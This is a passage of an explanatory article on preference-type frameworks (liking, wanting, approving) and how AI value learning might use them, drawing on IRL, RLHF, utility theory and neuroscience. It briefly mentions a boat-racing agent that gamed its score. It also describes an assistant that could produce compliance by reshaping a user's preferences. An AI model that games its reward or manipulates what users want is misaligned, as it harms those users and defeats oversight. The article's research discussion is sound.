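# Preference-type frameworks for modelling human values in AI alignment

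## What a preference type is and why alignment researchers use the idea

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or state of affairs above another. Preference-type frameworks sort a person's preferences into kinds, such as what she enjoys, what she feels driven to do and what she approves of, and treat each kind as separate evidence about what she values. Philosophers, economists and neuroscientists drew such distinctions before anyone applied them to machines. The distinctions matter to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values, because a system that learns values from data about people will soon encounter conflicting data.

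A woman on a diet might enjoy sugar, reach for it when it is in front of her, and disapprove of eating it. A household assistant that learns about her from only one source has to decide whether to keep biscuits in the cupboard.

If the assistant learns from her choices, it sees that she eats biscuits whenever they are within reach and infers that she prefers eating them to leaving them. Buying more biscuits then seems to serve her better. If it learns from her words, it empties the cupboard. It has no record of the enjoyment she gives up, and it adopts every error in what she said. She may have forgotten about birthdays, or sworn off all sugar because her doctor was in the room. If it learns from her pleasure, which it might read from her face, it puts the biscuits back. It also goes further than it would if it learned from her choices, offering her sweets when she has no urge for them because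 she smiles once she is eating.

Each conclusion fits its own data, so the assistant cannot tell that it has missed something. With two or three sources, it would at least detect a conflict and could stop to ask her. In 2018, Sabrina Kavanagh, Erin Linebarger and Nandi Schoots based a proposal on such conflicts, with liking, wanting and approving as the three types. Turchin and Denkenberger describe the proposal in *Literature Review*, a survey of what AI safety researchers had written about human values up to early 2019.

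### How a machine could learn what someone values

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes value learning as the challenge of building AI systems that learn human values and then act on them. Most proposals express what the system has learned as a reward function, a rule that gives each state of the world a number. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives these numbers, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings the largest total over time. If the rule is badly chosen, the system becomes very efficient at behaving badly. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) recounts how an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race.

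Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. But many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A function that assigns zero to every state explains any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. People also make mistakes, so the learner has to guess how they plan as well as what they want. If R is a person's reward function and p is her planner, the procedure that turns her goals into actions, then her behaviour is p(R). A dieter's snacking fits the theory that she loves sugar and plans competently, but it fits equally well the theory that she wants to stay slim and gives in to temptation. It also fits a reward function that penalises sugar, combined with a planner that always picks the worst option.

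In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied how much harder value learning becomes when a system must also learn a person's biases, according to a summary by FHI, Armstrong's research institute at Oxford. It becomes much harder, because nothing about the reward function can be inferred from behaviour without an assumption from outside the data, a result of Armstrong's that Turchin and Denkenberger quote. One assumption he considered is that regret gives true information about reward, so the dieter's remorse would be evidence against the sugar-loving interpretation. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that a person could in principle regret every choice she makes, which would make her regret useless as a guide. That seems right, though such cases may be rare. It matters more for preference types that anyone who uses regret is already adding a second kind of evidence to behaviour.

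In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, often by picking the better of two answers. Developers fit a reward function to these judgements and train the model to score well on it. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, groups RLHF with other methods that train models on preferences, including direct preference optimisation, which builds the preferences into the model directly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that RLHF sacrifices minority perspectives and context by pooling different people's signals into a single reward model. A single rater's judgements plausibly mix different kinds of preference too. She may favour the answer that pleased her or the one she would defend to a colleague, and the data doesn't record which.

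### What a utility function asks of a person

Economists and decision theorists usually represent preferences with a utility function, which gives option A a higher number than option B if and only if the person prefers A to B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out two conditions that a person's ranking must meet for such a function to exist.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. People often do not meet this requirement. For example, someone may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. Sometimes reflection could lead her to only one answer, which in a sense she already held. When it could lead to several, a system that asks her to decide may help create the preference it records.

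Transitivity requires that if a person finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, they also find A at least as good as C. Gustafsson (2022) gives an example of preferences that violate it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Someone can take her coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so in each case she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. To represent these preferences, a utility function would need u(1) > u(2) > u(3) > u(1), which no numbers satisfy.

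The standard argument that such a cycle is irrational is that a trader could exploit it. She starts with the one-lump cup, trades it for a cup with three lumps, and then trades that for a cup with two. The trader then offers her original cup back for a small fee. She pays it, and ends up with the coffee she started with and less money. Gustafsson finds this version unconvincing because someone who knew the whole scheme in advance could refuse an early trade. He constructs other versions that he argues work even against people with foresight.

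The drinker's cycle comes from how she combines two considerations, sugar intake and taste. On intake alone, she prefers one lump to two and two to three. On taste alone, she prefers three lumps to one but cannot tell one from two or two from three. Her indifference on taste is therefore not transitive, but her taste preferences contain no cycle. The cycle appears because she chooses by taste when she has a taste preference and by intake otherwise. An AI system would find her incoherent if it were given only her final choices, but if it were given the two considerations separately, it would find two sensible concerns and a poor rule for combining them.

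A further condition, independence of irrelevant options, applies to choices. If someone picks an option from a large menu, she should also pick it from any smaller menu that still contains it. A person who always takes the option with the highest fixed utility cannot break this rule, but polite people break it. In the encyclopedia's example a dinner guest named Erna declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, yet would have taken the apple had there been an orange as well. One can rescue her consistency by redescribing the option as "taking the last apple". To do so, the observer has to know about manners, which appear nowhere in a list of fruit. (Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, also has an axiom named Independence. It concerns gambles: if she prefers A to B, she should prefer a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with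 B in its place.)

A consistent ranking shows which outcomes a person prefers, but not how strongly. If the numbers assigned to two outcomes record only their order, scores of 3 and 1 mean the same as scores of 300 and 1. To measure strength, economists look at which gambles between outcomes a person will accept, which requires further assumptions about how they handle risk.

Li cites a study of two decision-making experiments in which about half the participants chose inconsistently, in ways that standard models of rational preference rule out. Sotala argues that inconsistency is far from the worst problem with utility functions as a model of human value. He objects that economists treat a preference as a black box that takes in the state of a person and of the world and outputs a decision, and that they ignore what happens inside it. In the "Less Is More" experiment, children can point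 at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and they receive the tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five even though they understand the rule, so a model based on their choices would represent them as preferring fewer treats.

The black box also omits the difference between wanting something and enjoying it. Sotala cites neuroscience showing that some interventions suppress one without the other. The black box provides no way to extend preferences to new situations either. American law once gave landowners unlimited control of the air above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress and the Supreme Court had to consider the rule's purpose, and they decided that overflight took little from landowners. The dieter's assistant faces the same kind of question when a new sweetener comes out, and it can answer only if it has information about why she avoids sugar.

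### Five ways to divide preferences

The table lists the main ways researchers have divided preferences into types. The division by level goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who discussed an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it.

| Basis of division | Kinds | Example | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental process | Liking, wanting, approving | The dieter enjoys a biscuit, reaches for it and disapproves of eating it | Neuroscientists, for wanting and liking; Sotala; Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots |
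| Evidence | Revealed, stated, ideal | She buys biscuits, says she wants none, and might settle on one a week if she had the facts and thought calmly | Economists, for revealed preferences; moral philosophers, for ideal ones; Gabriel |
| Level | Preferences about things, preferences about preferences | A smoker prefers to smoke and would prefer not to have that preference | Philosophers after Frankfurt; Armstrong |
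| Time | Immediate, later | Someone takes one apple today over two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days over one in 50 | Behavioural economists; Armstrong |
| Object | Oneself, the world | She wants to lose weight, and she wants schools to stop selling sweets | Philosophers and economists who ask which preferences bear on a person's own welfare |

These divisions cut across one another. A stated preference can concern today's lunch or her health at seventy, and it can be about her own cravings. The first two rows match only loosely, because choices don't always show what she wants and statements don't always show what she approves of. She can say that she craves the cake. She can also choose the salad because her colleagues are watching, or the cake because the canteen has nothing else.

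*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which people told an AI agent what they preferred, either by writing a prompt or by making choices from which the agent could infer the preference. As few as two choices matched the predictive value of a written prompt. The gap between the methods came largely from people's difficulty in putting their preferences into prompts, and it was widest among those whose behaviour showed more Allais-type patterns, the classic violations of the independence axiom for gambles. Participants also misjudged which method worked better and often chose the less accurate one. So when someone's words and choices disagree, the cause may be a badly written prompt rather than an inner conflict. A framework that assigned the words to one mental process and the choices to another would then wrongly imply that the two processes were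 in conflict.

### Gabriel's six targets

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, gives the broadest list of what an AI system might align with, with six candidates. Suppose the dieter tells her assistant to get her something sweet.

- Instructions: the system does what she tells it to do. It might buy a sack of sugar.
- Expressed intentions: it does what she means. It buys a dessert for one.
- Revealed preferences: it does what her behaviour shows she prefers. It buys the chocolate cake she always finishes.
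- Ideal preferences, which Gabriel calls informed preferences: it does what she would want if she were rational and informed. If she would then care most about her blood sugar, it buys fruit.
- Interests: it does what is objectively best for her, whatever she wants.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that. It might pass over a brand of chocolate because of how the maker treats its workers.

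Gabriel finds a problem with each target on its own. An AI that follows instructions literally may give people what they asked for rather than what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. Intentions can be misinformed or malicious. To find someone's ideal preferences, an observer must correct the ones she actually shows, which is not a purely empirical exercise. Even then, on David Hume's view, a perfectly informed and clear-headed person could aim to harm herself or others. Interests leave open how to trade one person's good against another's. Gabriel favours principles that combine several targets, such as room for personal direction within limits that protect other people. Only two of the targets on his list are preferences, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of the whole approach, observes that preference-based methods dominate both theory and practice.

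Gabriel raises three further objections to revealed preferences. First, people prefer things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction, extreme impatience or a wish to hurt themselves. Second, they have preferences about how others should live, such as about other people's sexuality, and some preferences are plainly malicious. Third, preferences adapt to circumstances, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. A person who has had little all her life may come to want little, so a system that serves her choices would be acting on preferences shaped by deprivation.

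Preference types would help a good deal with the first objection. They separate what the dieter and the unhappy addict like, want and approve of, though someone who harms herself out of ignorance may show no conflict until she learns the facts. Dividing preferences by mental process does little to answer the second objection, because a bigot can enjoy interfering with his neighbours, feel driven to do it and thoroughly approve of himself. Only dividing them by object identifies his preference as one about other people's lives, and someone still has to decide what to do with it. Adapted preferences are harder still to handle. A woman who has reconciled herself to deprivation may choose little, report that she is content and think it right that she has no more, so all three types match and the assistant detects no conflict. Considering her ideal preferences might reveal the error if we could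 tell what she would want after a life with better options, but nobody can observe that.

### Predicting people and serving them

Preference types have a descriptive use, predicting what people will do, and a normative use, deciding which of their preferences an AI system should serve. Suppose a model predicts very accurately that the dieter gives in at about ten in the evening if there are biscuits in the house. A supermarket could use the model to send her an offer at half past nine. A diet assistant could use it to make sure the cupboard is empty by then. Both rely on the same description of her, which gives no reason to prefer one use over the other.

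Gabriel treats this as a case of the distinction between facts and values. People can be mistaken in what they choose and in what they believe, so data about their choices cannot by themselves settle what an AI system ought to do. Researchers who start from the brain also have to move from facts to values, and they do so in different ways. Luke Muehlhauser, in a post that Turchin and Denkenberger summarise, distinguishes three systems by which people value things: one that works from a model of the world, one that repeats whatever succeeded before, and one close to reflex. He suggests that only the first should guide an AI. Sotala gives most weight to liking, on the intuition that things people want without enjoying are closer to compulsions, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. The two could accept every finding about the dieter's brain and still disagree about the biscuits. Under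 Muehlhauser's rule, an AI would probably follow her plan to lose weight, while under Sotala's it would also take some account of the biscuit, since she enjoys it.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the same problem more generally. If preferences operate at several layers, it is unclear which layer has authority. It adds that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI systems, so a system can achieve compliance by shaping what they want. An assistant could end the dieter's conflict by talking her out of the diet. She would then enjoy the biscuits, reach for them and approve of doing so, and the result would count as a success on every measure of her preferences.

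## Liking, wanting and approving

Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots wrote *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning* as a team at the 2018 AI Safety Camp in Prague, according to Turchin and Denkenberger. The paper defines three types of preference as follows.

- Liking is the pleasure a person feels during an experience.
- Wanting is the pull that gets her to seek something out. Neuroscientists call it incentive salience: the brain makes a thing, or a cue for it, stand out as attractive. On the proposal's definition, wanting always has to come before action.
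- Approving is her judgement that she should do something, because it serves her goals or fits her image of herself. Psychologists call such thoughts ego-syntonic.

"Wanting" can mean having a goal or feeling a pull. When the dieter says she wants to be slimmer, she is stating a goal, but when the smell from a bakery draws her across the street, she may have no goal in mind. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, whose work the proposal draws on, put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean the pull and omit the marks when they mean the goal. Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots use the word only for the pull. They mention goals only under approving, so the dieter's wish to be slimmer presumably belongs there.

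A person can like something or not, want it or not, and approve of it or not, which makes eight combinations. The proposal gives an example of each, inspired by a grid in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Approving reinforces low-effort behaviors* (2011).

| Liking | Wanting | Approving | Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Experiencing love | Romantic love |
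| + | + | − | Eating chocolate | Heroin, for an addict who enjoys it and wishes he weren't addicted |
| + | − | + | Many hobbies | Reading non-fiction, which he enjoys but rarely gets round to |
| + | − | − | Eating foie gras | Heroin, for someone who has never taken it |
| − | + | + | Running, just before the runner's high | Disc golf, which he plays daily and which makes him angry |
| − | + | − | A drug the addict no longer enjoys | Coffee, for a friend who gets nothing from it but has to have it |
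| − | − | + | Working | Helping in a soup kitchen |
| − | − | − | Torture | Torture |

Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots give three reasons for choosing these types. First, they conclude that the types are independent because every combination of them has an example. Second, people already understand one another through body language, actions and words, which correspond roughly to liking, wanting and approving. Third, the types draw on a large body of research, though nearly all of it concerns liking and wanting.

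### How Berridge separated liking from wanting

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward circuits, produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), Robinson and Berridge's review of their own theory, reports that Berridge thought so too until he watched rats' faces. Human babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar expressions. An experimenter can put a liquid into a rat's mouth and count these expressions, so the rat can show "liking" for something it has made no effort to get.

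Drugs that block dopamine did not reduce the rats' reactions to sugar, which suggests that dopamine does not produce pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues then used a nerve poison to destroy 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the two most relevant brain areas, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum. These rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips like healthy rats. A drug that makes food taste better without acting on dopamine increased their "liking" further, but they still would not eat. An observer who inferred the rats' preferences from their behaviour alone would have concluded that sugar was worth nothing to them.

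When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats worked harder for food and ate more of it, but their faces showed no extra pleasure. Depleted rats could also still learn. After an experimenter paired a sweet taste with sickness, they gaped at it in disgust. This counts against the idea that dopamine teaches animals which things are rewarding. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, a review that included a new study of depleted rats, Berridge and Robinson (1998) rejected both the pleasure and the learning explanations and argued that dopamine makes rewards attractive.

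The pattern also appears in people. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which drugs that suppress dopamine lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted a reward but not of how much they liked it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about rewards in general. The human evidence matters because the framework defines liking as felt pleasure, and a rat's face can only suggest what the rat feels. However, the rat and human studies both rely heavily on sweet tastes and drugs, so it is much less clear whether enjoying a friendship or a finished piece of work separates as cleanly from the motivation to seek it.

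### Why "endorphins" is too simple

In the 2018 proposal's shorthand, liking happens through endorphins and dopamine regulates wanting. The endorphin claim is misleading. The dopamine claim is roughly right, although Robinson and Berridge report that corticotropin-releasing factor, a stress-related messenger, can also increase the pursuit of rewards.

Hedonic hotspots are small brain regions where a local chemical change makes a rat show more "liking" for sweetness. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) lists parts of the nucleus accumbens, ventral pallidum, orbitofrontal cortex and insula, and maps another in the olfactory tubercle. Stimulating mu-opioid receptors there, which endorphins act on, increased "liking" for sugar. So did orexin, a messenger better known for its role in wakefulness and appetite, and muscimol, a drug that imitates the brain's main inhibitory messenger.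 Endorphins are therefore one of several routes to liking. Opioids can also increase wanting, since injecting them into the dorsolateral striatum made reward cues better at triggering it. Where a chemical acts in the brain matters as much as which chemical it is, so nobody could infer how much a person likes something from her endorphin level.

### Wanting something that has never been pleasant

Berridge's laboratory also got rats to want something they had only ever found disgusting. A metal lever came into the cage just before each taste of a solution as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then made the rats severely salt-deficient, which they had never been before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, though they had not yet tasted salt while deficient.

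Remembered pleasure cannot explain this, because the rats had none to remember. The experiment is weaker evidence that wanting can conflict with liking. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, discussing a similar experiment, points out that salt-starved rats would also like salt more once they tasted it. The rats wanted the salt before they had ever enjoyed it, but their wanting may well have agreed with how much they were about to like it.

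Addiction is a better case of wanting without liking. Robinson and Berridge base their theory on three findings: repeated doses of a drug make some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to it, the change lasts for months or years after they stop, and dopamine drives wanting rather than pleasure. The theory therefore predicts that reminders of the drug will make vulnerable people want it more and more, whether or not they still enjoy it. The review does not extend this to everyone who takes drugs. Only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and many users have ordinary reasons such as pleasure or relief from distress.

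In one experiment the review describes, cocaine users chose between two buttons that delivered injections. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel or to measurably affect the heart and circulation. The users said both buttons were giving them placebo and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. They neither enjoyed the drug nor knew they were choosing it, yet a system that learned from their choices would have recorded a preference for cocaine.

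Not all neuroscientists accept the separation of wanting from liking. Robinson and Berridge quote Nora Volkow and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 that weaker dopamine release leaves people with addictions feeling less euphoria, which implies that dopamine produces some pleasure. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, calls the dissociation "apparent". On his theory, genes or learning specify certain things as goals, and the same specification produces both the motivation to get them and the emotion felt on getting them. This is an efficient design, since an animal that enjoyed food but never looked for it would starve. But the two could still separate later despite their shared origin, and Berridge's dopamine-depleted rats did enjoy food without looking for it.

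A subtler challenge comes from *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, which models liking as a quick estimate of what something will turn out to be worth. The tongue reports on food within a second, while the gut takes much longer to report on its nutrients, and it is the gut's report that eventually sets how much an animal wants the food. The model borrows a technique called potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus to the reward at each step:

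F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ(s) estimates the long-run value of the present state, Φ(s′) estimates the value of the next state, and γ discounts the future. If γ is 1 and a sweet taste raises Φ from 0 to 5, the animal receives a bonus of 5 at once. When digestion is over and Φ falls back to 0, it receives −5. The bonuses speed up learning, and because they cancel, they don't change which food is best to seek.

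If this is right, liking is an early estimate and wanting a later estimate of the same quantity, and an AI system that added them together would partly double-count it. This would also weaken Sotala's suggestion that liking deserves the most weight, because an early estimate should be revised when better information arrives. However, the simulation is very simple and treats nutrition as the true worth of food. That may be reasonable for a hungry rat, but people don't eat birthday cake mainly for the calories.

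### Where approving comes from

Alexander added approving to wanting and liking to explain why people fail to do what they think they should. In his account, approving of an action reinforces it only mildly, while effort works as a punishment. Approval is enough to make people move an arm or make an announcement, which take almost no effort, but it is too weak to outweigh the effort of studying Swahili. People work around this by using easy actions to influence hard ones. Someone tells her friends she is starting Swahili so that giving up would embarrass her, and a dieter leaves the sweets in the shop because he knows he would eat them at home.

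Talking is one of those easy actions, so what people say tends to express what they approve of. Alexander concluded that if powerful machines acted on preferences that people typed in as commands, the result would be "an ultimate triumph for the ego-syntonic faction of the brain". The dieter's typed instructions would determine what was in the cupboard, and her hunger at ten in the evening would have no effect unless she typed that in too.

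Neither Alexander nor the 2018 proposal cites an experiment that isolates approving in the way Berridge isolated wanting. Experiments on rats can't currently do this, because nobody knows how to tell whether a rat endorses its own behaviour. Addiction gives some support for the distinction, because it shows that approving and wanting can conflict. Robinson and Berridge describe intense urges that persist despite a sincere desire to quit, though they also accept that damage to the front of the brain can weaken the judgement that holds such urges back. This evidence doesn't identify the process that makes someone approve of one thing rather than another.

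Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, proposes such a process in *Social drives 2* (2025). He argues that part of the brain's innate reward function, which he calls Approval Reward, responds to other people's feelings about us. A person feels good when someone she admires is pleased with her, and the reward then spreads to situations where she only imagines that person's reaction. When she thinks about herself, she imagines how she looks to others, so motives her friends would admire feel good to reflect on. She comes to regard those motives as her own, while motives her friends would look down on feel like intrusions.

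He gives the example of someone who is drawn to reading in bed and to walking alone outdoors. Among friends who admire the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, she will regard the walk as what she really wants and complain that she is addicted to her book. Among bookish friends, she will blame restlessness for taking her away from her reading. Her motives are the same in both cases, but the one she approves of depends on her friends.

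Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, attributes both urges and considered desires to the reward function, whereas many people attribute urges to human nature and considered desires to reason. He argues that Approval Reward produces most of the desires people endorse and that the rest of the function produces most of their urges. If he is right, an AI system that followed only what the dieter approves of would largely be following her friends' opinions about bodies. She may also have a good medical reason for the diet, and Byrnes allows that endorsed desires have other sources.

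The evidence for this mechanism is thin. Replying to a reader, Byrnes called his account somewhat speculative and said that, as far as he knew, scientists had not yet found the groups of neurons it requires. He expects them to be in the hypothalamus. Approving will have much weaker support than the other two types until someone finds a way to change what people endorse without changing their urges and pleasures.

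### Kahneman's utilities and the kinds of welfare

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew these distinctions differently, separating four things that economists had called utility. Suppose the dieter rates a slice of cake out of ten. She expects it to be an eight (predicted utility), enjoys it at about a four while eating it (experienced utility), and a week later remembers it as a seven (remembered utility). Decision utility is the weight the cake has in her choice. An observer infers it from what she gives up to get the cake, so crossing town in the rain would imply a large weight.

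Experienced utility is close to liking. Wanting is only part of decision utility, because plans and promises also affect what people choose. Approving has no counterpart on Kahneman's list, and predicted and remembered utility don't match any of the three preference types, though Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots did consider remembered preferences as a further type.

The grid runs into trouble because it leaves out prediction. One of Alexander's boxes contains heroin, for a person who has never taken it and bets that he would like it. That prediction could be wrong. Alexander says he would neither want to volunteer at a soup kitchen nor enjoy it, but several readers told him that volunteering feels surprisingly good once you are there. If that were true of him, the soup kitchen would belong in the box with his non-fiction. He replied that, so far, he hadn't found it so.

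Welfare researchers also distinguish between pleasant and unpleasant feelings, felt desires, judgements about what is better or worse, and choices. Liking corresponds to the feelings, but wanting corresponds to only some of the felt desires, and approving to only some of the judgements.

Felt desires include aversions, such as fear and disgust, whereas incentive salience is only an attraction. The grid has to record an aversion as a minus under wanting, the same mark it gives to indifference. Alexander's non-fiction and torture therefore both get a minus, even though he doesn't get round to the non-fiction because nothing pulls him towards it and he would run from torture.

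People can judge a whole life as well as a single act. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that leaves you each morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose. You have an ample supply, and neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If we count satisfied desires one by one, your life is going very well. Most people would probably judge it worse than the life they have, and that judgement compares whole lives rather than single acts.

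Choice is the most doubtful of the four kinds. The philosopher Chris Heathwood imagines a being that pursues goals without caring about them. It plays chess to win, but takes no joy in winning and doesn't mind losing. He argues that winning does the being no good. The framework is consistent with his view to the extent that it treats choices as evidence of wanting rather than as a separate preference type.

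### What the eight examples establish

The argument that liking, wanting and approving are independent is that all eight combinations occur. The eight examples do show that knowing whether a person likes and wants a thing is not enough to tell whether she approves of it, and the same holds for the other pairs. That is enough to justify recording the types separately. But the examples don't justify treating them as three unrelated sources of evidence, because traits can occur in every combination and still be related. People can be tall or short and heavy or light in any combination, for example, yet height is one of the causes of weight and the two are strongly correlated.

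Liking, wanting and approving probably affect one another. Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots say that approving of an activity may make it more pleasant, and they suggest modelling the types as a system of interacting parts. In Alexander's account, approval reinforces behaviour, so it can presumably create some wanting over time. The negative counterparts of liking and wanting may also be harder to separate. The philosopher Adam Shriver argues that in physical pain, for both rats and humans, the unpleasantness and the desire to escape do not occur separately.

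One of the proposal's examples also conflicts with its definition of wanting. The proposal defines wanting as something that must always precede action, but it lists working as something people approve of and neither like nor want. People who don't want to work still go to work, so either they do want to in the defined sense, or approval can move them without wanting. Habit causes a similar problem. Robinson and Berridge retell an old story about a man who was explaining to a visitor that eating an apple is a splendid way to avoid smoking, when the visitor pointed out that the man was smoking. He had lit up automatically after finishing the apple, apparently without wanting the cigarette.

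A commenter on the 2018 proposal described a more serious case of action without wanting, in which a soldier obeys an order because he has to, although he doesn't like, want or approve of it. The order has the same signs as torture, but he carries it out. One reply is that he wants to avoid punishment, so he is really choosing between obeying and a court martial. That probably covers many soldiers, but it requires a definition of wanting that includes fear, and an observer has to know about the court martial to make sense of what the soldier does.

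Another commenter proposed deserving as an extra type. People who were emotionally abused as children often say they want to be happy, but hesitate or say no when asked whether they deserve to be. This may be a split within approving rather than a fourth type. The definition of approving combines two tests, whether something serves a person's goals and whether it fits their self-image. Happiness is one of these people's goals, but it doesn't fit their idea of what someone like them should have. With a single score for approval, their answers would depend on which test the question brought to mind.

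A reader of Alexander's post argued that the list is complete because people want a thing before it happens, like it while it happens, and approve of it afterwards. Another reader replied that people can approve of something beforehand and still want it while they are doing it. This seems decisive, since the dieter disapproves of the biscuit before, during and after eating it. Finding an example of every combination of liking, wanting and approving cannot show that the list is complete either. Someone who added deserving might find examples of all sixteen combinations, and would then have as good a case for four types as the proposal has for three.

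Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay, whose work Turchin and Denkenberger summarise, start with a longer list of seven emotional systems that mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Turchin and Denkenberger object that this choice may be arbitrary too, since other models of animal motivation probably exist. The longer list does distinguish some cases that look the same under the three types. A dieter might eat cake because she is grieving, or because a new bakery has opened and she is curious. In both cases she wants the cake, enjoys it and disapproves of eating it, but a good assistant would probably respond to her differently in each.

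## Measuring each type of preference

Nobody can observe liking, wanting or approving directly, so Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots propose to measure each through something it affects. A researcher first chooses a list of states, such as the possible states of a living room. A household assistant then collects three kinds of data about the person who lives there.

1. For liking, it films her face as she goes about her life, classifies her expressions and converts them into a number for each state. Body language or a questionnaire could replace the face.
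2. For wanting, it records what she does and infers a reward function by IRL.
3. For approving, it gives her the list of states and asks her to put a number on each one.

This produces three reward functions over the same states. For "biscuits on the coffee table", the dieter's assistant might record 6 for liking, 9 for wanting and 2 for approving. Someone has to put the three functions on a common scale before combining them.

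The measurement depends heavily on which states are listed. The states have to describe what happens to the dieter as well as what is in the room, because she smiles when she eats a biscuit, but her expression may not change when she is in a tidy room with biscuits in it. The proposal's own example of a dieter uses short episodes, such as being on a diet, seeing sugar and eating it. If the list leaves out birthdays, the assistant will average her reaction to birthday cake with her reaction to biscuits she ate on a bad day.

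The three methods also cover different states. She can rate a house without biscuits even if she has never lived in one. But the assistant has no film of her face in that house, and it can only guess what she would want there based on her behaviour elsewhere.

No published study appears to have carried out the whole procedure. In 2018 its proposers named a small questionnaire study as the next step and suggested taxi drivers as a second group, because researchers were already applying IRL to taxi data. Ellis and Huang's comparison of choices with written prompts partly overlaps with the procedure. The other evidence on whether it would work comes from research on each method separately.

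### Reading liking from a face

To score liking from facial expressions, the assistant has to assume that pleasure shows on the face, that it shows in much the same way each time, and that the thing being scored caused it. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) write in *The emotion–facial expression link* that developers of several automatic recognition tools took the link between emotion and facial expression for granted while psychologists were still debating it. Some psychologists regard emotions as genetically hardwired and genuinely displayed on the face, while others regard them as socially constructed.

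*Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) sets out the challenges to inferring emotion from facial movements. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pools studies of whether happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise each occur with the expression that theory predicts. In studies that measured full expressions, the average co-occurrence effect was 0.13, and Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that there was no meaningful association. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argues that the same data show a substantial association, larger than 76 per cent of the pooled effects previously reported in personality and social psychology.

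Both sides could be right about the numbers, because an association can be strong by the standards of social psychology and still be much too weak for the assistant to judge how much one woman is enjoying one biscuit. The assistant can average over months of evenings to remove random errors, but not a consistent one, such as a habit of smiling less when she is alone.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos. Expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people reported feeling, despite large individual differences. An assistant used by one person over time could perhaps learn how her face shows what she feels. It would need her reports of what she felt, and any errors in those reports would carry over into its readings of her face.

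Pleasure may be one of the easier feelings to read from a face. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios, and fear, happiness and surprise were the only emotions they portrayed with moderate reliability. But viewers interpreted the same photographs differently once they knew the scenario, so the assistant would need to know the person's situation. It might also need to know whose faces its classifier was trained on and who labelled them. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that people everywhere read the same emotions in faces. That study concerns how people interpret expressions rather than how they produce them, but a classifier trained on human labels would learn the labellers' interpretations.

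Berridge knew what his rats were reacting to, but a dieter smiling in her living room may be reacting to the biscuit, a message from her sister, or a guest's joke that she didn't find funny.

A questionnaire avoids these problems by asking her directly. But a questionnaire given a week later measures remembered pleasure, and one given while she is eating interrupts the pleasure it is supposed to measure. Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots think a brain scan might be the most accurate measure, but few people would wear a scanner while eating at home.

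### Why behaviour cannot settle what someone wants

IRL needs an assumption about how well people plan, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why observing behaviour can never supply it. The paper imagines an observer that already knows a person's complete policy, π, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so it would learn nothing from watching her for longer. The observer only has to split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p such that p(R) = π.

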